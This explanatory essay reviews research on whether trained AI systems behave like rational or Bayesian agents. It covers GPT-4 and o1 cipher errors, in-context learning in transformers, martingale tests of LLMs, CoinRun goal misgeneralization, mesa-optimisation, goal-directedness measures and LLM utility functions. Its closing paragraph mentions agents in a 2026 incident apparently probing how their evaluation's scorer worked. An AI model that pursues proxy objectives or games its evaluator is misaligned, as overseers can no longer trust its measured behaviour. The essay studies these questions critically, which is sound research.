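OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used. In all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It was nearly as accurate at forming words from second letters (99.9 per cent) as from first letters (100 per cent), but used far more tokens for second letters.

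McCoy and colleagues see these results as support for their approach. They expected training in reasoning to improve o1's performance and next-word prediction to leave traces, which they call "embers of autoregression" (autoregression is next-word prediction). Both happened, but this was a weak test, because if the traces had vanished, they could have said that the training in reasoning had outweighed next-word prediction. The theory fits a wide range of results because it has two objectives and no measure of their relative influence.

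Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) found some related evidence in newer but much smaller models. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, they gave random strings of letters to two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of Meta's Llama 3.2, and asked which shift had produced them. A random string provides no evidence for any shift, so an unbiased model should give all 26 possibilities, including no shift, the same probability. All three models favoured some shifts over others. The Gemma models concentrated on a few, mostly small shifts, and the larger one strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because of Caesar's cipher.

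Cheng and colleagues call the result a prior but treat it as a summary of the model's behaviour rather than something the model stores. They did not test whether the models decode likely sentences more accurately, so their experiment is evidence about the preference for common ciphers but not about the larger effect of likely answers.

GPT-4's figures of 51 and 13 per cent come from a June 2023 version, and the o1 figures come from a September 2024 preview, so neither pair shows how large the effect is in the leading models of 2026. To measure it, researchers would need to find tasks on which those models still make mistakes and stop them from running code. McCoy and colleagues informally observed that a version of GPT-4 able to run programs did much better on their tasks, as one would expect, since a program that shifts letters works equally well on "owl" and "own".

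## Transformers trained on urns, described as Bayesian learners

McCoy and colleagues could only estimate what text GPT-4 had learned from. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on sequences they generated themselves, so they could work out the best possible predictions without looking at what a network did. They studied in-context learning, a network's adaptation to the examples in its input.

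In their simplest setting, the researchers made a fixed set of 4 to 4,096 urns, choosing the proportions of the different balls in each urn at random. For every training sequence, they picked one urn and drew 128 to 320 balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. The network had to predict each ball from the earlier ones, and nothing in the sequence identified the urn.

### Two ideal predictors

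Both predictors are Bayesian. The *memorizing predictor* has a prior that covers only the training urns, while the *generalizing predictor* has a prior that covers every urn the researchers could have made, with the same probabilities they used to make the training urns.

Suppose there are two training urns containing only red and blue balls, one 90 per cent red and the other 20 per cent red. A sequence begins red, red, blue. The likelihood of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for the mostly red urn and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for the other. The memorizing predictor's prior gives the urns equal probability, so its posterior is 0.72 for the mostly red urn and 0.28 for the other. Its probability that the next ball is red is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.70.

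The generalizing predictor starts with a uniform prior over all proportions of red, which leads to a simple rule:

probability of a colour = (balls of that colour so far + 1) / (balls so far + number of colours)

This gives 3/5, or 0.60, for red. (The appendix to the paper leaves the number of colours out of the denominator, but the probabilities would then sum to more than one.)

Each predictor is Bayes-optimal for a different environment. The memorizing predictor does better on sequences from the training urns, but it can do very badly on a new urn. If 60 of the first 100 balls from a new urn are red, the memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 90 per cent urn and gives red a probability of 0.90. The generalizing predictor gives 61/102, or about 0.60.

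Wurgaft and colleagues defined the same pair for two other kinds of task:

| Task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predict balls from an urn | Weighs the training urns by how well they explain the balls so far | Counts the balls of each colour and adds one |
| Predict a number from a noisy linear rule, given examples | Weighs the training rules by how well they explain the examples | Estimates a new rule from the examples |
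| Label an item, given other labelled items | Uses the labels of similar items from training and ignores the examples | Uses the labels of similar items among the examples |

### From generalizing to memorizing

To see which predictor a network resembled, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated

relative distance = ½ × (1 + (distance from generalizing − distance from memorizing) / distance between the two)

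where each distance is a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. The result is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing one.

Networks trained on a few tasks soon behaved like the memorizing predictor. Those trained on many tasks behaved like the generalizing predictor, often for all 100,000 training steps. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks came close to the generalizing predictor early on, then moved towards the memorizing one and got worse at new tasks as they did. Other researchers had already found the effect of the number of tasks and this later loss of generalization, which they call *transience*.

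These results are puzzling because training only improves predictions for the training tasks, and the memorizing predictor is best at those. It is not obvious why a network would ever resemble the generalizing predictor.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues answer this with a rational analysis of training. They treat the network as a learner that weighs the two predictors as hypotheses about its training data, and then averages their predictions:

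network's prediction = w × memorizing prediction + (1 − w) × generalizing prediction

The weight w is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor. After N steps of training, its log odds are

log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × loss gap − complexity gap

The loss gap is how much worse the generalizing predictor does, on average, on the training tasks. The complexity gap comes from a prior that favours simple predictors. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data as far as they could and took the size of the smallest file. They then raised each size to the power β and took the difference. The memorizing predictor has to store every training urn, so its file grows with the number of urns, while the generalizing predictor needs only a short rule.

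This account has three free parameters. A higher α means the network learns less from each further step of training, β controls how much complexity counts, and γ sets the scale of the evidence.

For example, suppose α is 0.5, γ times the loss gap is 0.1, and the complexity gap is 20. After 10,000 steps, the evidence for memorizing is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The log odds are 10 − 20 = −10, so the network predicts almost exactly like the generalizing predictor. After 40,000 steps, the evidence is 20 and the two predictors have equal weight. After 90,000 steps, the log odds are +10 and the network almost matches the memorizing predictor. If more urns doubled the complexity gap to 40, the crossover would take four times as many steps, 160,000.

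### How well it predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested 72 versions of the three tasks, varying sequence length and network width, among other settings. For each version, they did 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They fitted the three parameters separately for each version, using 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and number of tasks and holding out the rest.

The account's predictions matched the networks' predictions with an average rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns, an average R² of 0.97 on the linear rules, and an average agreement of 0.92 on labelling. The researchers report an "almost perfect prediction" for both fitted and held-out conditions, but they give no separate score for the held-out ones. The held-out conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them probably meant interpolating between known results.

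The account's new predictions were a harder test. It implies that networks approach the memorizing predictor more and more slowly but change abruptly around the crossover, and the urn networks did both. It also implies that the time to transience grows faster than the number of urns. The researchers tested this by training one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million. The time did grow faster, although the last two networks to cross over did so later than predicted.

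Another implication contradicted a 2023 conclusion by Allan Raventós and colleagues that above a certain number of tasks, further training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks approached both predictors, but the memorizing one faster. They think most would eventually cross over to memorizing, though the time this takes could become infinite if the two predictors gave the same answers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead hypothesizes a critical diversity of training data above which a network never switches to memorizing. This is hard to settle by experiment, since a network that has not crossed over after 10 million steps might still do so later.

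### Explanation or redescription?

The two predictors follow from the tasks and Bayes' rule, so nobody could adjust them to fit a network. Critics of models of perceived speed objected that the priors were flexible, but that objection does not apply to this part of the account. The weight on each predictor is much less constrained.

The usual simplicity prior, which halves the probability for each extra bit (β = 1), penalised complexity much more than the networks seemed to. If every training step counted equally (α = 0), the account predicted that the networks would memorise much sooner than they did. The networks therefore do not behave like an ideal Bayesian with the usual prior. Wurgaft and colleagues treat both differences as constraints under which the networks are still rational, but they infer the size of each constraint from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They also found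 that the best-fitting β was smaller for wider networks, which makes sense if larger networks can implement complex predictors more easily, but these values also came from fitting the networks' behaviour.

The researchers also left out the earliest part of training, when no mixture of the two predictors matched the network. In three versions of the labelling task, they multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five, because the networks memorized small sets of items more readily than the file sizes implied. Some networks stopped changing before they matched the memorizing predictor. Gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, sometimes fixed this. In one case, though, it worked when the researchers first built up to the full rate over 500 steps but failed when they did so over 5,000.

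The account could still have failed. As long as the memorizing predictor does better on the training tasks and α is below 1, more training can only increase that predictor's weight. If networks had memorized first and generalized later, no values of the three parameters could have reproduced that order. The trade-off therefore explains the direction of change, but the timing depends heavily on fitted values.

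*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve weighing hypotheses. On this account, a network moves toward the memorizing solution throughout training but learns a simplified version of it first, like approximating a complicated curve with a smooth one before adding the finer bends. The simplified version happens to resemble the generalizing predictor, so early generalization is a form of underfitting. The account also implies that a network typically won't fully reach the generalizing predictor, so researchers could compare the two explanations by measuring how close networks get.

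Wurgaft and colleagues do not claim to have found either predictor inside a network, so theirs is an as-if account. They also fitted it only to sequences from the training tasks, though the predictors can disagree most on new tasks, such as the urn with 60 per cent red balls. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses a stricter test for a similar kind of network. It calculates the best Bayesian predictions for data with a known structure, then checks whether they match both the network's average loss and its response to controlled changes.

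### Examples as evidence about a concept

Large language models learn from text that nobody generated from a known set of tasks, so researchers cannot simply write down the right prior. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that such a model learns to infer a hidden "concept" behind each document, such as the usual format of a biography, because this helps it predict what comes next. When a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then mentions Marie Curie, the model can use the same ability to work out that a nationality should follow:

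P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

A prompt like this differs from most biographies, which would go on to Einstein's occupation and not to Gandhi. Suppose each example triples the odds of the right concept over a rival, but the unusual jump to another person halves them. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and ten examples multiply them by about 58. If the jump instead cut the odds to a quarter, each additional example would lower them. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions become optimal with enough examples if the evidence in each example outweighs this kind of mismatch. Their proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that the right concept is one of those that generated the text.

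They also trained networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in a prompt, and the hidden concepts were crucial to this. But larger networks did better than smaller ones with the same training loss. The theory does not explain this difference because it concerns only the distribution of the text.

### A test that needs no particular prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for the *martingale property*, which a Bayesian must have whatever the prior. If the order of the observations is irrelevant, as it is for balls from an urn, a Bayesian should give red the same probability for the next ball as for any later one.

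After red, red, blue, the generalizing predictor gives the next ball a 0.60 probability of being red. If that ball is red, the probability for the following one rises to 4/6, and if it is blue, it falls to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.60, the same as before. A model that fails this test can come to assign a higher probability to red by generating a few balls itself and adding them to its input, without any new evidence.

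Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, 50 random binary outcomes and had them continue the series. Most models passed when they generated 25 more outcomes, although GPT-4 often failed, and failures were more common when they generated 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model they tried except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. For two of the models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly than it should have as the data increased. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

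That conclusion is too broad. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going astray at each step has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, so failures on long series are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. A Bayesian's predictions also need not have the martingale property if the Bayesian suspects that the urn changes over time, but a defender who gives this reply has to specify which changes the model allows for. Every language model gives a probability to every possible sequence, and its predictions follow from those probabilities, so in a trivial sense all language models are Bayesian. The hypothesis is informative only if it specifies the model's assumptions, for example that all the balls come from one unchanging urn. Falck and colleagues' results count against that more specific hypothesis.

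*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that ignoring the order of the examples is not enough to pass. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever colour has been drawn more often, and 0.5 to each colour when they are tied. After red, red, blue, it gives red a probability of 0.9 for the next ball. But its probability of red for the ball after that, averaged over the two possible results of the next draw, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

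Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples affects transformers' predictions, but propose measuring how much this raises expected loss. If the Bayesian probability of red is 0.60 and a model gives 0.55, its expected loss rises by only about 0.007 bits, whereas giving 0.90 would raise it by 0.45 bits. They found that transformers' predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples. This is a reasonable way to measure performance, but it uses Bayes' rule as a benchmark and no longer as a description of what the model computes.

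### Coins, stated beliefs and calculation

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked small open models to predict coin flips. Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias. The researchers call these priors miscalibrated, which is correct if the coin is fair. But the models had learned to predict text, and if people write about heads more often than tails, favouring heads may be the best prediction.

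Examples influenced the models more than instructions did. Gupta and colleagues showed models 100 flips of a coin whose probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not match the models' predictions, but a version that gradually discounts older flips matched some of them almost perfectly. Discounting makes sense if a coin can change, though the researchers fitted the discount rate to each model's behaviour. A model that discounts this way would pass the martingale test even though the order of the flips affects its predictions, so passing doesn't show that a model ignores order.

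*BayesBench* (2026) gave models one flip at a time and compared their predictions with the same add-one rule that the generalizing predictor uses for urns. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while larger ones were often far too confident. Gupta and colleagues had also found no clear benefit from size. But *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated the probabilities of propositions more consistently, so the effect of size may depend on the task.

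Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models that can reason at length and run code. One task asked a model to identify a fictional protein from experimental results. The researchers supplied the prior and compared the model's stated probabilities with the correct posterior. They report that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they did not reason, but that modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. They also report that models using code could closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula.

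These models can evidently apply Bayes' rule when they have a prior and enough time to calculate, as a statistics student can. This does not establish Xie and colleagues' claim that a model makes such inferences implicitly whenever it continues a prompt, just as the student's exam results would not show that she also updates correctly when she guesses how long a film will last.

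## The CoinRun agent and the objective a trained system has

McCoy and colleagues explained GPT-4's mistakes from its training task, and Wurgaft and colleagues did the same for their urn networks. Explanations of this kind can fail even for a system that has learned its task very well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known example, an agent that learned to play a video game.

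*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and the level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

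Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for each coin. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but seemed to use them for something other than the reward.

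Counting coins can hide this failure, since an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment, in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues had earlier compared their agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

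The experiment is several years old and used a small network trained only on this game, so it is weak evidence about how often the AI systems of 2026 fail in this way. It is still useful because the researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded and could change one feature of the game at a time.

### What the agent was pursuing

In the training levels, running to the end fits several objectives equally well. Langosco and colleagues separated some of them by moving the coin, and others by letting the agent pass through the end wall:

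| Possible objective | Coin at the end | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the wall | Runs through the wall |
| None, only learned reactions | Runs to the end | Depends on the reactions | Depends on the reactions |
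| *What the agent did* | Ran to the end | Usually ran to the wall | Ran through the wall |

The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behavior better than the other two goals. But a simple set of reactions, such as running right and jumping whenever something is in the way, would produce the same results. A level in which the only route to the right begins with a detour to the left could help distinguish the goal from the reactions. An agent that takes the detour is probably doing more than reacting, although one that doesn't may just be bad at finding routes.

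Looking inside the agent did not settle what its objective was either. Like many reinforcement-learning systems, it had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward would follow and so guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going. Someone who inferred the agent's objective from its critic would have expected it to stop there.

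Agents failed in similar ways in mazes. One agent learned to collect keys and open chests, but was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

In another maze, the agent was trained with a yellow line as the reward. When later offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers intended, because the agent could not have learned from training whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines. In the coin case, the intended goal is clear because the game's scoring rule specifies it.

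### Training objective and learned objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. Its example is a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in a bottle. The cap does this, but it doesn't look for ways to do it. A network has a *training objective*, the loss or reward by which training adjusts it. It may also have a *learned objective*, a goal that the trained network itself pursues. The training objective is close to a selected-effect function, since it concerns why the network has its particular weights.

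Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some criterion represented inside it. That criterion is the system's learned objective, or "mesa-objective". They distinguish it from a *behavioural objective*, which an observer could infer from the system's actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though it may be only to do what a bottle cap does.

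Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agent searches in this way. "Move right" is its behavioural objective, but the agent may have no learned objective in the strict sense. Whether it searches matters for predicting what it will do in a new situation. A system that searches for ways to get further right could find a route that never appeared in training, whereas a collection of reactions would probably work only in situations that resemble those in training.

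Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution, though only as an analogy. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet many people decide not to have children, because they have goals of their own. This shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce creatures that pursue another.

The AI researcher Alex Turner goes further in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that we shouldn't think of reward as a goal at all. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". During training, it changes a network's weights so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations.

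Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to put the rubbish away, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training has never strengthened any computation about pressing buttons. He would call the robot a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

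One could object that training should produce agents that seek reward, because it favours agents that get a lot of it. Turner replies that training favours anything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If the rewarded object is always red, training also selects for reaching red things. This is a good reason not to assume that a trained agent will seek reward, but it doesn't show that the agent won't. Varying the colour of the rewarded object can stop training from selecting for reaching red things, but no variation stops it from selecting for seeking reward.

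Turner later limited his argument to methods that adjust an agent's policy directly, without a model of the environment. The argument doesn't cover an agent that plans by predicting the reward from each action, because reward is already part of that agent's calculation. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed language models that are first trained on text and then with reinforcement learning. The text probably includes a good deal about reward, so such a model may already have computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

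### Why the two objectives might coincide

The CoinRun agent was never trained on a level where getting the coin and moving right required different actions, so its failure doesn't show that training is bad at instilling an objective when the evidence for that objective is clear. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at getting coins that had been moved.

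That is a surprisingly small change. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about 55 per cent of the time, as the baseline did in the 2023 experiment, then an agent that ignores it in two levels out of every 100 misses only about 0.9 coins. Losing less than 1 per cent of the possible reward was apparently enough for training to favour a different policy.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level. It learned to get coins anywhere, even though the training levels did not cover every position. In maze experiments, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed somewhere in a region at the top right, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

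There is also a theoretical case, based on proofs that under certain conditions a reinforcement-learning method will arrive at the best possible policy for its reward. In value iteration, for example, a high reward in one state gradually raises the estimated value of every state from which the agent can reach it. Once the estimates settle, an agent that follows them acts as if it were pursuing the reward from wherever it starts. Turner objects that these conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The proofs also do not apply to the CoinRun agent's failures, because they occurred in states it never encountered during training.

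Hubinger and colleagues expect a system, given enough training, to score well on its training objective in situations like those it trained on. This weaker claim explains why a rational analysis based on the training task can work. For ordinary CoinRun levels, "it does whatever gets the coin" predicts the agent's behaviour as well as "it moves right", and it fails only when someone moves the coin.

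How closely the two objectives match therefore depends largely on whether training varies the things that will vary later. Designers can easily move a coin, but they may not notice every other feature that accompanies success by chance. In the 2023 experiment, which tested a way around this problem, the improved agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no information about reward there. It learned to go back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

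### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise way to compare candidate objectives. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal imperfectly than by assuming that it acts at random.

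They assume that a system making a single choice takes each action with a probability that rises with its expected utility:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

If β is 0, the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Among all policies that achieve a given expected utility, this is the most random one, so it adds as few further assumptions as possible. The score is then

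goal-directedness = average log probability of the actions at the best-fitting β − average log probability at random

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting each move by tossing a coin gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so would one that always went away from it, because β can be negative. The measure detects that the cheese affects the mouse's moves, and the sign of β shows whether the mouse tends to go towards it or away from it.

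The same calculation distinguishes two objectives for a simplified CoinRun agent, which stands in the middle of a corridor, chooses once between left and right, and always goes right:

| Where the coin is | Score for "get the coin" | Score for "get further right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On either side equally often | 0 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends on the situations in which researchers observe the system. Two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

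When researchers don't know the goal, they can try a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score, but the result depends on what the class includes. A clockwork mouse that turns left, right, right and left, whatever is in front of it, scores nothing for goals about cheese that appears on a random side. But if the class includes goals about the mouse's own moves, one of them rewards this sequence of turns, like the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, and the clockwork mouse gets the maximum score. Researchers then can't use the score to distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from a wind-up toy.

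MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding the system's own actions from the variables that the goals can concern. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative, for the same reason. However, leaving out the actions isn't always enough. In a maze without randomness, the mouse's position after every step reveals all its moves, so a class of goals about positions at particular times can reproduce its behaviour just as well.

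They also tested the measure on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because success became weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But when they searched over many possible goals, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its path better than the goal it had been given.

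### Does the score belong to the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores can't objectively measure a system and only indicate how well it fits the formal model a researcher has chosen.

In some of their examples, the measure can't detect a goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so a mouse looking hard for cheese scores zero. It also scores zero if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this, since they present the score as evidence of a goal and say that an agent without such evidence may still be goal-directed. In these examples, putting cheese in the maze would provide the evidence.

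The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that satisfies its hunger. Researchers can offer it other food, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, but each test leaves finer distinctions unresolved. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that there is no general way to separate a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. That seems right, although the difference will not matter for many predictions.

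A variation on the mouse example also supports their view. Suppose the mouse can only smell the cheese, its nose is right 80 per cent of the time, and it always follows its nose, so it reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A researcher whose model assumes that the mouse knows where the cheese is will give the mouse a score of 0.19. A researcher whose model includes only the smell will give it 0.69, because the mouse always does the best it can with what it knows. The behaviour is the same, so the difference in score comes entirely from the models.

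But researchers can test a mouse's sense of smell separately and reject the model that gets it wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method of this kind by Everitt and colleagues. It measures a system's abilities in controlled conditions, calculates the best a system with those abilities could do, and compares this with what the system does. The result still depends on a model, but researchers have checked part of that model independently.

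Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals can't be found in agents, because the networks just classified points and had no environment to act in. The probes also used raw weights, whereas the successful Othello probe used the network's activity while it processed a game.

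They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic multi-agent simulations, since the usual models become intractable when agents respond to one another. They accept that existing measures may still be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. A defender of these measures can add that some models are better than others, even though the score depends on which model is used. For example, "move right", unlike "reach the wall", predicted that the agent would go through the wall.

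### Utility functions for language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that large language models have value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 per cent, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results.

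To summarise a model's choices, they gave each outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((mean of x − mean of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

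The formula constrains the choices because it has to account for 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes with only 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. It could have failed if models had often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better as the models got larger.

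Mazeika and colleagues then looked for other signs of utility maximisation. The larger the model, the closer its utility for a gamble was to the average utility of the possible results, weighted by probability. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities changed little when they translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options or added pages of unrelated programming material.

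These results are good evidence that large models' answers are consistent, but calling that consistency a value system requires more evidence. The main experiments record stated preferences, and even the question about the painting requires only an answer in words. A model that ranked outcomes by how favourably people usually write about them would also have few cycles and stable utilities, however it acted when given a task. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities are more similar to one another, and they suspect shared training text is the reason.

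Combining the two orders can also make choices look more coherent than they are. If a model always answers "A" for a pair, each outcome gets 50 per cent in the combined result. The formula treats this as indifference between the outcomes, although the model was responding to their position.

The most widely quotable of the paper's results need particular care. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did not get this figure by asking for an exchange rate. They fitted a curve to the utilities for different numbers of lives in each country:

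utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by a gap g, the exchange rate is e^(g/a). With a gap of 0.46 and an a of 0.2, the rate is about 10 to 1. If a were 0.4, the same gap would give about 3 to 1. A modest difference in a model's answers can therefore produce a large ratio, especially if the answers depend little on the number of lives. Nobody observed the model making a trade at that ratio, but the ratio may still reveal a real bias, and Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves fit closely.

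The fitted utilities also differ from both kinds of objective in the CoinRun case. No developer rewarded these models for preferring poverty reduction to a kayak, so the utility function isn't the training objective. It would be a learned objective only if the models used it to decide what to do. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could read the utilities from the models' internal activity, increasingly well in larger models. But as with the Othello board, probing alone doesn't show that the model uses the information. A stronger test would be to give a model a task with several possible results, without asking about its preferences, and check whether the utilities fitted to its earlier answers predict which result it brings about.

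In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers inferred that OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Their evidence included transcripts from the agents, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.
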